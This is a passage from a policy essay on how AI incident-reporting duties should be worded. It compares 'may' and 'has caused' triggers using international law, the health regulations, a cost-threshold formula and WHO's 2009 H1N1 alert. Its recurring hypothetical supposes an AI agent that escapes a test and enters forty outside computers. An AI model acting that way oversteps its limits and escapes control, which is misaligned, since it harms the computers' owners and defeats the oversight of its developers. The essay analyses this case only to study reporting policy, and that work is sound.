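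When one decision in five is reviewed, the government notifies in the first and third rows. The rule leads it to report the clear cases, and the standard leads it to report some harmful events that the rule would have left out. When one in 20 is reviewed, the government does not notify in any row, and the wording of the trigger makes no difference.

Real officials don't think only about penalties. Some want to warn people, and a clear number may help them persuade a superior who would rather wait. The table leaves out this advantage of rules. But the lack of review still seems to explain most of the freedom not to report, which the argument from vagueness attributes to the wording.

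### Reasons, verification and other witnesses

Procedural rules can narrow a government's discretion without a court. Under Article 11 of the International Law Commission's text, a state that has received no notification can request one if it has reasonable grounds to believe that an activity may put it at risk of significant harm, and it must document those grounds. If the state it asks still thinks it has no duty to notify, that state must document its reasons too, and the two must promptly consult if the first state isn't satisfied.

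Having to give written reasons makes a weak "no" more embarrassing and leaves a record that somebody can check later. California and New York have no similar requirement for incidents that a developer decides not to report. But the article applies to planned and continuing activities, and it allows a "reasonable time" for the answer, whereas an AI version would need a limit in hours. The requesting state also needs more than a vague fear, so a government that doesn't know an agent has been in its hospitals can't use the procedure. The procedure might not have helped Chile either, since Chile never alleged a risk of harm.

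Outside verification is even slower. If two states can't agree within six months on how to settle a dispute, Article 19 lets either of them demand an impartial fact-finding commission. Each state names one member, and if they can't agree on a chair, the UN Secretary-General can appoint one. Neither government can block the inquiry, but they only have to consider its report in good faith. The United States and China also seem unlikely to let such a commission read an AI company's internal logs.

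Article 14 addresses that worry by letting a state withhold information vital to its national security or to industrial secrets. The state must still provide as much as it can, such as a general description of the risk and the possible harm. This might be enough in the escaped-agent case, because the owners need to know which machines the agent entered and when, and a list of addresses and times reveals little about how the model works.

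Reports from third parties do not depend on the notifying government. Sweden exposed the Chernobyl accident because fallout crossed its border and set off instruments there. An intruding agent may also leave traces in the logs of the computers it enters, but the computers' owners have to look for those traces and then work out whose agent left them.

### Two officials and one escaped agent

Imagine two officials in Washington who have to decide whether the escaped agent falls under Article 17. Both want to apply the text correctly.

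The first says no. She doubts there were any "physical consequences", because the agent sent instructions over a network and damaged no equipment. Nobody is hurt and nobody has reported a loss. Checking forty computers and changing their passwords might cost the three organisations $100,000 in total, which is detectable but hardly significant. The developer has also shut the agent down, so even if there was an emergency at the weekend, it is over by Monday afternoon.

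The second official says yes. He thinks changing what a computer does is a physical effect, and that no government's policy decision came between the test and the intrusion. The articles cover risks as well as proven harm, and the logs are too incomplete to rule out that the agent copied medical records or passwords. If it did, somebody could still use them, so shutting down the agent would not have ended the danger. He also recalls the Costa Rican road, where the wetlands beside the route made the Court take the risk more seriously. Nobody in Washington knows yet whether any of the forty computers controls something as sensitive.

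More facts would settle part of the officials' disagreement. If the machines turned out to run a water plant, the first official would probably change her mind. But they also disagree about whether an intrusion that forces strangers to check forty computers is significant in itself, and the Commission's text leaves that judgment to whoever is deciding. If the first official is on duty that Monday, Washington sends no notification, and Beijing can't ask for her reasons because it doesn't know anything happened.

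## "May" clauses and who bears the uncertainty

The two officials in Washington disagree partly about what to do while nobody knows what the agent copied. A drafter can settle that part by choosing the trigger's verb. If the trigger covers events that "have caused" harm abroad, the duty-holder can stay silent until somebody proves harm. If it covers events that "may cause" harm, the duty-holder has to notify unless it can rule harm out, which it can't do here because of the gap in the logs.

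### From "results in" to "may constitute"

American state law is at the strict end. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, stolen weights and loss of control count only once somebody is hurt, as in California. To meet opponents' concerns, California's legislators limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill.

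Both states also have a 24-hour deadline for an "imminent risk" of death or serious injury. In California's clause, which CounselStack reproduces, the deadline applies when the developer discovers that "a critical safety incident" poses that risk. The clause therefore shortens the deadline for events that already qualify as incidents, but it doesn't make other events reportable, even if they pose the same risk.

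Article 28 of the 1997 UN Watercourses Convention, which governs shared rivers, defines an emergency as a sudden situation that "causes or poses an imminent threat of causing, serious harm" to other states. "Imminent" has more to do with timing than with probability. A dam with a one-in-ten chance of bursting tonight poses an imminent threat, while a dam that will almost certainly burst in three years arguably doesn't. A test of imminence suits floods better than stolen passwords, which a thief may not use for months.

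The nuclear convention sets a stricter threshold for the chance of a release than for its effects abroad, so it can exclude the more dangerous of two accidents. According to the text in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a release of radioactive material must be occurring or "likely to occur", and the accident must have caused, or be one that "may" cause, a release across a border that "could be" significant for another state. Suppose a release has a 60% chance of occurring, a 20% chance of crossing a border if it occurs, and a 10% chance of being significant there if it crosses. The overall chance of significant contamination abroad is only 1.2%, yet the state probably has to notify. If a release had a 40% chance of occurring and would certainly contaminate a neighbour, the state might not have to notify, because 40% is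 arguably not "likely".

At the loose end, the International Health Regulations cover events that "may constitute" an international emergency.

| Wording | Where it appears | Would it cover the escaped agent on Monday afternoon? |
|---|---|---|
| "Results in" or "causing" death or injury | California, New York | No, since nobody is hurt |
| "Likely to occur" | Nuclear convention | Unclear, since nobody knows how likely it is that the agent copied data |
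| "Imminent threat of causing" serious harm | Rivers convention | Probably not, since the agent is off and any misuse of data could come much later |
| "May constitute" an emergency | International Health Regulations | Probably, since the logs don't rule out serious harm |

Drafters need to watch for a second meaning of "may", which gives permission without creating a duty. Under Article 3 of the nuclear convention, for example, states "may notify" others of accidents outside the main trigger. The "can" in Bessent's description of the US–China channel is similar.

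People also disagree about what probability such words express. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who led the office responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) he recalled answers from 20% to 80%. Official scales now define some of these words, but they differ. "Likely" means at least 66% to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 55% to 80% to American intelligence agencies.

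Lawyers may set the threshold for "likely" lower still. In *Re H*, a 1996 child-protection case, the British House of Lords had to decide what it meant for a child to be "likely" to suffer significant harm. The majority held that it meant "a possibility that cannot sensibly be ignored", given how grave the feared harm was. On that reading, "likely" is close to "may", and a 40% chance of a radioactive release would easily qualify.

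### Article 6 of the International Health Regulations

Article 6 of the *International Health Regulations* (IHR, 2005) requires each state to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of any event in its territory that "may constitute a public health emergency of international concern". An event need not involve any sick people, because the definition includes an occurrence that "creates a potential for disease".

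The Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations* explains that a state has 48 hours to assess a report of an urgent event, using a chart of four questions. If the event qualifies, the state then has 24 hours to notify. National officials who hear of a strange pneumonia at 9 a.m. on Monday therefore have until 9 a.m. on Thursday at the latest.

Sometimes officials know too little to answer the four questions. Article 8 then lets the state consult the WHO by keeping it informed and discussing what to do. Under the 2005 text, a state "may" consult. Governments amended the regulations in 2024. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), a marked-up version, shows that a state now "should" consult "in a timely manner", which is firmer advice but still not a duty. The amendments have bound most countries since September 2025, though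 the United States rejected them.

The WHO's *Notification and other reporting requirements under the IHR (2005)* describes a notification as the start of a confidential dialogue between the organisation and the state. The WHO generally may not share the information with all other governments until it has declared an emergency, confirmed that the disease is spreading internationally, or found evidence that the state can't contain it.

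The regulations thus require a state to decide only whether an event might be an emergency, and leave the WHO's director-general to decide whether it is one. Once the state has notified the WHO, the WHO's staff share the work of resolving the uncertainty. If states had to notify the WHO only of confirmed emergencies, each would investigate alone while its neighbours were exposed to a risk they didn't know about.

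The timetable allows time to send samples to a laboratory, so it is too slow for AI. Someone could sell passwords from the forty computers within the first 48 hours. The order of the steps would be easier to copy. An AI developer would make a quick check, notify if an emergency is possible, and then keep investigating.

### How probable an emergency has to be

The probability at which notifying becomes worthwhile depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that an event is an emergency, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed event. A duty-holder that notifies has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, because it pays F only if the event proves harmless. One that stays silent has an expected cost of pM. Notifying is cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

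p > F / (F + M)

M should include only the damage that a notification would prevent. If nobody could act on the warning, M is zero and there is no reason to send it. Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient before a diagnosis is certain, as Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer set out in *Therapeutic Decision Making* (1975).

Suppose a false alarm costs $1 million, all of it borne by the developer, and a missed emergency costs $99 million in total. The developer ought to notify once the probability of an emergency reaches 1%, or 1/(1 + 99). But if the developer would bear only $4 million of the damage from a missed emergency, its own threshold is 20%, or 1/(1 + 4).

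The difference matters for every event with between a 1% and 20% chance of being an emergency. If 100 events each have a 5% chance, reporting all of them would lead to about 95 false alarms, which cost $95 million. Reporting none would miss about five emergencies, which cost $495 million, but the developer would pay only $20 million of that, so a developer that considers only its own costs would report none.

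"May" is meant to close this gap by lowering the legal threshold from around the duty-holder's 20% towards the 1% that is best for everyone as a group. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles take the same approach, defining risk to include both a high probability of significant harm and "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm".

### Whether wording is enough

Replacing "has caused" with "may" wording makes silence at 5% a breach of the law, which lets a regulator punish it, but doesn't change F or M. Under "has caused", there would be nothing to punish until harm occurred, so the penalty requires the "may" wording. Whether the penalty works depends on its size.

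The committee notes that California caps its civil penalty at $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier draft. If a developer were certain to pay $1 million for each emergency it failed to report, a missed event would cost it $5 million instead of $4 million, and its threshold would fall from 20% to about 17%. If it expected to pay in one case out of five, the threshold would be about 19%. Lowering the threshold to 1% would take an expected penalty of $95 million.

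With these figures, reducing the cost of a false alarm is much more effective. If legal protection and confidentiality cut F from $1 million to $100,000, the threshold would fall to 2.4% without any penalty. A tenfold cut in F has the same effect as a tenfold increase in M and is usually easier for a legislature to achieve.

Wording alone can slightly lower F, the cost of a false alarm. A company that reports under "has caused" tells officials it believes it did harm, while one that reports under "may" admits much less. An engineer who wants to warn people can also point to the word "may" to persuade a reluctant manager. But neither effect seems likely to reduce F tenfold, so a "may" clause probably needs protection for honest reports that turn out to be wrong.

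Existing AI laws offer some protection to developers who report. According to act legal, the European Commission does not consider reporting a serious incident an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. California and New York forbid developers from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer whose careful report proves mistaken should be safe from that charge.

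But the exemption doesn't stop the owners of the forty computers from suing. The New York text also requires the office that receives incident reports to consider passing them to the state's attorney general, so a developer's lawyers will still worry about who can read the reports, even though the public can't.

India's written policy goes further. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that India's guidelines provide for a national incident database to which people can report without the threat of a penalty, and that India was the only one of the 20 jurisdictions to leave out penalties by design. A separate Indian report on finance recommends "a tolerant, good-faith approach" to encourage early disclosure. In South Korea, the financial regulator has approved immunity for computer outages that happen during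 AI security testing and patching, according to MLex's *South Korea issues guidelines on responding to AI-related financial cyber threats* (2026). That immunity doesn't cover reporting, but it addresses a similar fear.

Aviation provides better evidence. In 2001 Denmark made it compulsory for pilots and air traffic controllers to report safety incidents, and protected those who reported from punishment. The Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) records that reports to the Danish air traffic service rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. The law introduced the duty to report, confidentiality and protection together, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from each. Individual controllers also mainly fear losing their licences, whereas an AI company has lawsuits and competitors to worry about as well.

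Protection has to exclude some conduct, or a company could avoid liability for recklessness by reporting it quickly. The American Aviation Safety Reporting System waives penalties for pilots who report within ten days, but not for deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. An AI law could similarly protect the decision to report an escape, but not whatever caused the escape.

States can't give each other much protection of this kind. Washington and Beijing could agree to keep notifications secret and not to treat them as admissions of responsibility. But neither could promise that the other's notification wouldn't affect its military planning or its view of the other's AI companies.

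### Precaution and its critics

A "may" clause applies the precautionary principle that people should act against a serious threat before scientists have confirmed it. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In the 1998 Wingspread Statement, a group of scientists, lawyers and activists went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. A "may" clause shifts the burden similarly, because a developer needs some reason to think an event is harmless before it can stay silent.

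The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is probably the best-known critic of this principle. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argues that strong versions of it give no guidance, because precautions carry risks too. A ban on the insecticide DDT protects wildlife but may lead to more deaths from malaria, so a principle that forbids any possible harm would forbid both banning DDT and spraying it. He thinks people overlook this because they focus on the danger that is easiest to picture and neglect how improbable it is.

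The objection does apply to notification between rivals. One official might tell Beijing about every odd event, while another might say nothing because a misunderstood message could start a crisis. Both are being cautious, and the principle gives no way to choose between them. The formula does, at least roughly, because F includes the harm that a notification might do.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner defends precaution for a narrower set of cases. He argues that decision-makers should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome if they have no reliable probabilities, would gain little by gambling, and face some options that could end in disaster. He also requires the feared outcomes to be realistic. Sunstein accepts a similar rule for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, so the two positions are closer than their labels suggest.

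The escaped agent probably doesn't meet Gardiner's conditions, since its worst realistic outcome, such as stolen medical records, would be bad but not disastrous. An agent that had copied itself onto machines nobody could find might meet them. In either case, a confidential notification is a modest precaution, because it doesn't require anyone to shut down a model and the sender can correct it the next day. Sunstein's criticism is much stronger against bans than against notifications.

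### Notifying before harm from AI

Few AI duties apply before harm occurs. Gomez and colleagues regard California's item on deceptive models as the only trigger in the Californian and European laws that works without confirmed harm. They give three conditions that together justify notifying earlier:

- There is little time to intervene.
- Severe, irreversible harm is highly probable unless somebody acts.
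- No single organisation can see both how the danger arises and what harm results.

The conditions about time and visibility fit the formula well. If there is little time, waiting for proof makes the notification worthless. If the developer can't see the harm, as with stolen weights, waiting won't produce proof.

The requirement of high probability is harder to accept. If a missed event would be a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, the formula supports notifying at a probability of about 0.1%. Gomez and colleagues cite as precedent the rule that states must always notify the WHO of even a single case of smallpox. One case justifies notification because the possible harm is so large, even though it doesn't make an international epidemic highly probable. Their criteria also automatically escalate every loss of developer control, whatever the chance of severe harm. It would be more consistent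 to ask whether the harm is probable enough given its size.

South Korea's guidelines for the financial sector contain something close to a pure "may" clause. They ask firms to report immediately when an AI incident that risks growing into a threat to the whole financial system "has occurred or may occur". Schwab and colleagues interpret this to mean that a concern is enough, without further judgement by the firm. That seems slightly too strong, because the firm still has to judge whether the incident could threaten the system. For example, a bank wouldn't report a chatbot that might give a customer the wrong opening hours.

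The guidelines took effect on 22 June 2026. They are voluntary, according to MLex's *South Korea revises finance-sector AI guidelines to reflect new risks* (2026), and state no consequence for a firm that doesn't report. Korea has therefore combined very demanding wording with almost no pressure to follow it, although a bank may hesitate to ignore its regulator. Reports under the guidelines would be useful evidence of what wording alone can achieve, but no results have been published yet because the guidelines are too new.

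### Events without a track record

The formula needs a probability, and nobody has a good estimate for a new kind of event. One engineer might put the chance that the escaped agent did serious harm at 0.1%, and another at 10%. If the threshold is 1%, they reach opposite conclusions, and neither can prove the other wrong.

Past escapes are of limited help in estimating the risk of serious harm. If each escape independently has probability p of causing serious harm, the chance that none of n escapes does so is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5%, a common cut-off in statistics, and solving for n gives the number of escapes without serious harm needed for reasonable evidence that the true probability is lower than p.

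| Probability to rule out | Harmless escapes needed in a row |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |

A developer that only has to rule out a 20% chance of harm could relax after 14 harmless escapes, but ruling out a 1% chance would take 299. By then the agents would be far more capable than those in the early records, so the assumption of a constant probability would no longer hold.

The choice between "likely" and "may" matters more when an event is unprecedented. Staff who have no idea of the probability will usually conclude that a "likely" trigger isn't met and that a "may" trigger is, so the drafter's choice of word in effect decides beforehand what they should do when they don't know.

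### "May" without a floor

Taken literally, "may" covers every software fault, because any fault might conceivably lead to a disaster and no engineer can prove that the probability is zero. A threshold of zero makes sense in the formula only if false alarms have no downside, but they always take up at least the time officials spend reading the reports.

In practice, no company would report everything. Each would choose a threshold below which it didn't report, and a company that considered its own costs would again choose about 20%. Without a floor (a minimum amount of evidence or probability), "may" therefore gives companies back the discretion it was supposed to remove. It also exposes honest companies to being judged in hindsight, because any event that becomes an emergency "may" have been one on the first day.

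The health regulations use a chart of questions to avoid the problem. Other drafters add a qualifying word or phrase. "Credible" usually describes a source or a scenario, so a developer can ignore an anonymous rumour or a chain of events that no expert finds plausible. "Reasonable grounds" requires facts about the particular event, which somebody else can examine later.

| Event | "May" alone | "Credible" risk | "Reasonable grounds" to suspect harm |
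|---|---|---|---|
| An agent tries to reach the internet and a firewall stops it | Yes | Arguable | No |
| An anonymous post claims an agent has escaped, but complete logs show nothing | Yes | No | No |
| An agent enters forty outside computers and the logs are incomplete | Yes | Yes | Probably |

"Reasonable grounds" looks like the better minimum threshold for developers because it gives a regulator something to check. But a company with poor logs will have fewer facts and so fewer grounds. A drafter could address this by counting missing logs as grounds when an agent is known to have entered someone else's computer.

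What the developer must have grounds to believe also matters. The EU's code of practice sets a two-day deadline if a model is "reasonably suspected to have caused" serious disruption of critical infrastructure, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The disruption must already have happened, and only the model's part in it can be in doubt. New York's "reasonable belief" also applies to whether an incident has occurred. Neither standard would help with the escaped agent, because everyone knows what caused the intrusion and the doubt is about the harm. The European code does cover near misses, but Schwab and colleagues found that the test is whether the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier case for the model's safety has been materially undermined. A developer could decide that a badly configured test network is not evidence about the model and leave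 that case unchanged.

American law sets a floor by requiring banks to report a transaction if they know, suspect or have "reason to suspect" that it involves certain crimes, and it protects them from customers' lawsuits over the report. "Reason to suspect" also covers a bank that suspected nothing but should have, so carelessness doesn't excuse a failure to report. Banks and other businesses with similar duties, such as casinos and securities firms, sent about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year, so even clauses with a floor can produce a large number of notifications.

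A drafter could instead require notification whenever the probability of serious harm is at least 1%. This would resemble a rule, but the developer would still estimate the probability. Few companies would record an estimate of 1.1% if 0.9% let them avoid reporting, and with so little data a regulator would struggle to show that 0.9% was wrong.

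## Over-alerting and the 2009 H1N1 declaration

A trigger that covers events which only "may" be emergencies will produce false alarms, and people may stop listening if there are too many. The best-known complaint about over-alerting concerns the pandemic of a new H1N1 influenza strain, popularly called swine flu, that the World Health Organization (WHO) declared in June 2009. Most people who caught the virus recovered without treatment. Governments ended up with millions of unused vaccine doses, according to Medical Xpress' *WHO simplifies pandemic alert system after criticism* (2013). Some politicians and journalists suspected that drug companies had influenced WHO's decisions.

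It is tempting to treat the episode as evidence against open tests. But the declaration that drew most of the complaints followed a rule.

### Two ways to raise the alarm

WHO had two alert mechanisms in 2009 and used both for H1N1. Under the International Health Regulations, its director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after hearing from a committee of outside experts. The event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other states through the spread of disease, and be one that may require a coordinated international response. This open-ended test governs WHO's own alert, while Article 6 covers when states must notify WHO.

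The other mechanism was a scale of six influenza phases, which WHO had set out in guidance for national planners. The upper phases depended on where the virus was spreading:

- Phase 4 required verified human-to-human transmission that could sustain outbreaks in a community.
- Phase 5 required sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries in one of WHO's six regions.
- Phase 6, a pandemic, also required such outbreaks in at least one country in another region.

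None of these criteria depended on how ill people became. Officials had to judge whether an outbreak was "sustained", but otherwise they only had to count countries and regions, so the phases were close to a pure rule.

### From La Gloria to phase 6

The fullest account of what followed is WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), the report of an outside review committee led by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine. By 6 April 2009, Mexican officials had counted 444 cases of flu-like illness in La Gloria, a pig-farming community of about 2,600 people. WHO's regional office noticed local press reports and asked Mexico about them on 12 April. Mexico confirmed the outbreak and said it might be an international emergency. On 23 April, laboratories in Canada and the United States found that Mexican patients had the same new virus as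 two children in California, both of whom had recovered.

| Date | WHO's decision | What it knew about spread | What it knew about severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April | International emergency; phase stays at 3 | Outbreaks in Mexico and a few cases in California and Texas | Nearly 1,000 mostly unconfirmed cases in Mexico, including 59 deaths |
| 27 April | Phase 4 | Confirmed cases in Canada, Spain and the United Kingdom as well | Too little data for a global assessment, as WHO concluded the next day |
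| 29 April | Phase 5 | 148 confirmed cases in nine countries | First death outside Mexico, an infant in Texas |
| 11 June | Phase 6 | 26,563 confirmed cases in 73 countries two days earlier | Most patients recovered without medical care; WHO called the severity "moderate" |

WHO had good evidence of mild illness a month before it declared phase 6. On 11 May it reported on its website that, outside Mexico, the virus tended to cause very mild illness in otherwise healthy people. On 9 June Keiji Fukuda, a senior WHO official, told reporters that a move to phase 6 would not mean the disease had become more severe.

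WHO also waited before applying its own rule. At its annual assembly in May, several countries pleaded with it not to declare phase 6 without good evidence of sustained transmission elsewhere. John Mackenzie, who chaired the expert committee advising the director-general, later said they had wanted to be "absolutely certain", because the move had a number of ramifications. For example, phase 6 would activate some governments' vaccine contracts.

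Many countries had also written their pandemic plans for a much deadlier virus. H5N1 bird flu killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections, though it rarely passed between humans. If a virus that deadly had begun to spread easily between people, geographic spread alone would have been a good enough sign of disaster. Because H1N1 was much milder, its spread was a poor sign of disaster, and the phase rule was over-inclusive.

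### The web page

For more than six years, WHO's page on pandemic preparedness had described a pandemic as causing epidemics worldwide "with enormous numbers of deaths and illness". On 4 May 2009, five weeks before it declared phase 6, WHO removed those words without marking the change. Critics later said that WHO had rewritten the definition so that a mild disease would qualify.

WHO replied that the sentence was a description and had never been part of the formal definition. Peter Doshi concluded in *The elusive definition of pandemic influenza* (2011) that WHO had never had a formal definition. Its plans of 1999, 2005 and 2009 defined phases, and WHO based its June 2009 declaration on the definition of phase 6. Deleting the sentence therefore did not affect whether H1N1 qualified.

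This clears WHO of the specific charge, but the criteria had changed in other ways. Under the 1999 plan, WHO would declare a pandemic when disease patterns indicated that serious illness and death were likely in at least one part of the population. The 2005 plan listed severity among the factors that might distinguish phases 3 to 5. The 2009 plan separated severity from the phases, and WHO posted it on 25 April, the day it declared the emergency. Doshi adds that H1N1 would not have counted under the 2005 plan, which required a new virus subtype. The 2009 plan required only a new mixture of existing viruses.

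Work on the new plan had begun in November 2007, and more than 600 public comments had come in before anyone knew of the virus, so the timing is not as bad as it looks. Nicholas Phin, of England's Health Protection Services, noted in *Living forwards, understanding backwards* that the 2009 plan described phases 5 and 6 together as the pandemic period, which also supports WHO's case. On that reading, WHO had already declared a pandemic on 29 April, five days before it edited the page.

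### The charges and the review

In June 2010 the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, published *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), a joint investigation with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. It reported that some experts advising WHO had financial ties to makers of antiviral drugs and vaccines. In an editorial drawing on the investigation, *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, the journal's editor, Fiona Godlee, noted that one expert had written WHO's guidance on antivirals while receiving payments from Roche, which makes the antiviral Tamiflu. Godlee also objected that WHO was keeping the membership of its emergency committee secret.

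The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of members of national parliaments, made a broader complaint. Its resolution of 24 June, *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), expressed alarm at the conduct of WHO, the European Union and national authorities. AFP's *Council of Europe calls for WHO flu handling probe* (2010) quoted a text that found "overwhelming evidence" that WHO had "vastly overrated" the pandemic's seriousness.

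WHO had been rejecting claims of industry influence for months, according to *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Its director-general, Margaret Chan, wrote in a letter that commercial interests had not entered her decision-making "for one second" (quoted in Mara (2010), *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*).

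Fineberg's committee had access to internal documents and interviewed staff, advisers and companies. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions or tried to, and noted that WHO had delayed phase 6, which is hard to reconcile with a rush to sell vaccine. The committee also thought the early evidence justified concern. Of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals between late March and 1 June, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. Many were young. In August 2009, advisers to the American president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 deaths in the United States. The midpoint of that range was about five times the actual number of deaths.

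The committee found plenty to criticise as well:

- WHO never produced a consistent, measurable account of severity. It used "mild" and "moderate" without defining them, sometimes for a patient's illness and sometimes for the whole pandemic.
- The scale had more phases than there were different responses to them.
- WHO edited its web pages without explanation and was slow to admit that it had caused confusion.
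- It kept the experts' names secret for over a year. Five of them and an adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest, which WHO had judged too minor to exclude anyone.
- Chan consulted only three of the experts before moving to phase 5.
- WHO stopped its routine press conferences after declaring phase 6, when people most needed an explanation of what the phase meant.

The EU's disease agency, ECDC, interpreted the report in its summary, *WHO's Final Report on the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, as finding that WHO had not exaggerated the pandemic's severity. That is fair to what WHO officials said, but people who heard the word "pandemic" in June 2009 may have thought the disease was more severe than officials described.

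The death toll is also ambiguous evidence of over-alerting. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but later estimates ran from 105,700 to 395,600, according to *Fineberg* (CIDRAP, 2014). Those estimates are similar to the toll of a fairly mild seasonal flu. But H1N1 took more years of life because it killed many children and young adults, while seasonal flu mostly kills old people.

### Whether "pandemic" should imply severity

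Doshi's article appeared in WHO's journal with several replies. He argued that the label "pandemic" has to imply severity. Governments have separate plans for pandemics because they expect a pandemic to need a different response from seasonal flu, and those plans are hard to justify if a pandemic needn't be any worse than seasonal flu.

Heath Kelly, an Australian epidemiologist, disagreed in *The classical definition of a pandemic is not elusive*, citing a textbook definition of a pandemic as an epidemic over a very wide area that crosses borders and usually affects many people. By that definition the 2009 outbreak was a pandemic, and WHO declared it several weeks late. ECDC agreed in *Issues around the definitions and severity of pandemic influenza* that it qualified. Kelly wanted authorities to measure severity separately and to stop tying vaccine production to the declaration. They might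 then have bought much less vaccine, or none.

Kelly's proposal seems better, because how widely a virus spreads and how deadly it is vary independently, and a single word can't convey both. A virus can spread everywhere and kill few people, or stay in one valley and kill most of those it infects. If each combination calls for a different response, people need to know both.

But severity is much harder to measure early on. Phin recalled that in September 2009, estimates of the share of confirmed patients who died still ranged from 0.3% to 2.5%. Kelly put the eventual figure at 0.01% to 0.03%. The main reason for such gaps is that doctors mostly test people who are very ill. If 10,000 people catch a virus and two die, the fatality rate is 0.02%. If laboratories confirm only the 400 worst cases, it appears to be 0.5%.

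The United States had a five-category severity scale, ranging from fewer than 0.1% of patients dying to 2% or more. The estimates Phin recalled covered every category except the lowest, which is where Kelly's figure puts H1N1. A rule that required both phase 6 and a fatality rate of at least 0.1% would therefore probably have led to the same declaration, at least if officials had relied on those estimates. WHO had considered a global severity index in 2008 but decided that conditions varied too much between countries.

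### Which trigger caused the alarm

Critics mainly attacked the phase 6 declaration. The emergency declaration of 25 April, which WHO made under the open test, drew much less criticism, although WHO then knew far less about the virus. So the H1N1 episode is weak evidence that open tests cause over-alerting, and better evidence that a clear rule can force officials to raise an alarm they know will be misunderstood. Under an open test, Chan could have taken into account in June how mild the illness was. She might not have done so, since public health officials generally prefer to err on the side of caution.

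A supporter of rules could reply that WHO chose a bad rule, and that reply has some merit. The phases measured what officials could observe, and WHO's advisers left out severity partly because they couldn't measure it reliably. Anyone writing a fixed trigger for AI incidents would be tempted to do the same. Under a rule based on the number of countries affected, the escaped agent would count as an incident in two countries within a day, before anyone knew whether it had done any harm.

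The dispute was also about an alert, not the Mexican government's notification to WHO on 12 April. Neither the *BMJ* nor the Council of Europe blamed Mexico for sending that notification. If every notification under an open test were as well founded, there would be little reason to complain about false alarms.

After Mexico reported its H1N1 outbreak in 2009, other countries cancelled flights and banned Mexican pork, although there was no evidence that pork spread the virus and WHO advised against trade restrictions. In a later survey, six of 56 countries said they had restricted animals or goods from affected countries, and two said they had refused entry to people. The lesson may be that notifications should stay confidential for as long as possible, so that a state can report early without alarming the public.

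### The 2013 phases and the Ebola delay

WHO revised its influenza guidance in June 2013. The new guidance cut the scale to four phases (interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition), put more weight on risk, and encouraged countries to make their own risk assessments, according to Medical Xpress. The director-general would decide whether to declare a pandemic after hearing from experts. These changes moved WHO from a rule towards a standard. The United Kingdom had already proposed a national plan that ignored WHO's phases, because global counts of affected countries had been little use to a country that had its first cases in April 2009.

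The new definition of a pandemic still didn't mention severity. It was a "period of global spread of human influenza caused by a new subtype". Read literally, this also excluded the 2009 virus, because H1N1 was an old subtype. Fineberg said in 2014 that WHO had yet to explain fully how severity fitted into the definition.

WHO soon faced the opposite criticism over Ebola, that it had acted too late. Guinea notified WHO of an outbreak in March 2014, and Médecins Sans Frontières warned in June that the epidemic was out of control. WHO declared an international emergency on 8 August, after 1,711 reported cases and 932 deaths. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people. A panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain, concluded in 2015 that WHO had delayed the declaration without good reason.

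The H1N1 criticism may have helped make WHO too cautious about Ebola, but there were other reasons. Internal messages obtained by the Associated Press show that officials worried in June 2014 that the affected governments might take a declaration as a hostile act. WHO had also been sparing with declarations before Ebola. Fineberg's committee thought WHO had set "a rather high threshold", probably because a declaration took so much work, and named cholera in Haiti and polio in central Asia in 2010 as events that could have qualified.

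The rule thus produced an unpopular alert in 2009, and the open test allowed a late one in 2014. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but in both the affected state had already notified WHO, and the disputed decision was WHO's.

Stocking's panel also thought that WHO needed an intermediate level of alert, so that it could call for help before a full emergency. Governments instead added a tier above the existing one when they amended the health regulations in 2024. A "pandemic emergency" is an international emergency that meets four further conditions. The disease must be, or be at high risk of, spreading widely within and between several states, exceeding the capacity of their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. It must also require rapid, coordinated international action across government and society.

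This definition deals with the main complaint about the 2009 declaration, because an infection that spreads everywhere without straining hospitals doesn't meet it. In June 2009 most countries' hospitals were coping, so H1N1 would probably not have met it. But in late April, with deaths mounting in Mexico and no reliable data, an official could have argued that hospitals were at "high risk" of being overwhelmed. The new tier does little about the Ebola problem, because WHO still has no formal step below an international emergency, and it gives the director-general one more decision to make.

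### Heavy fines and too many reports

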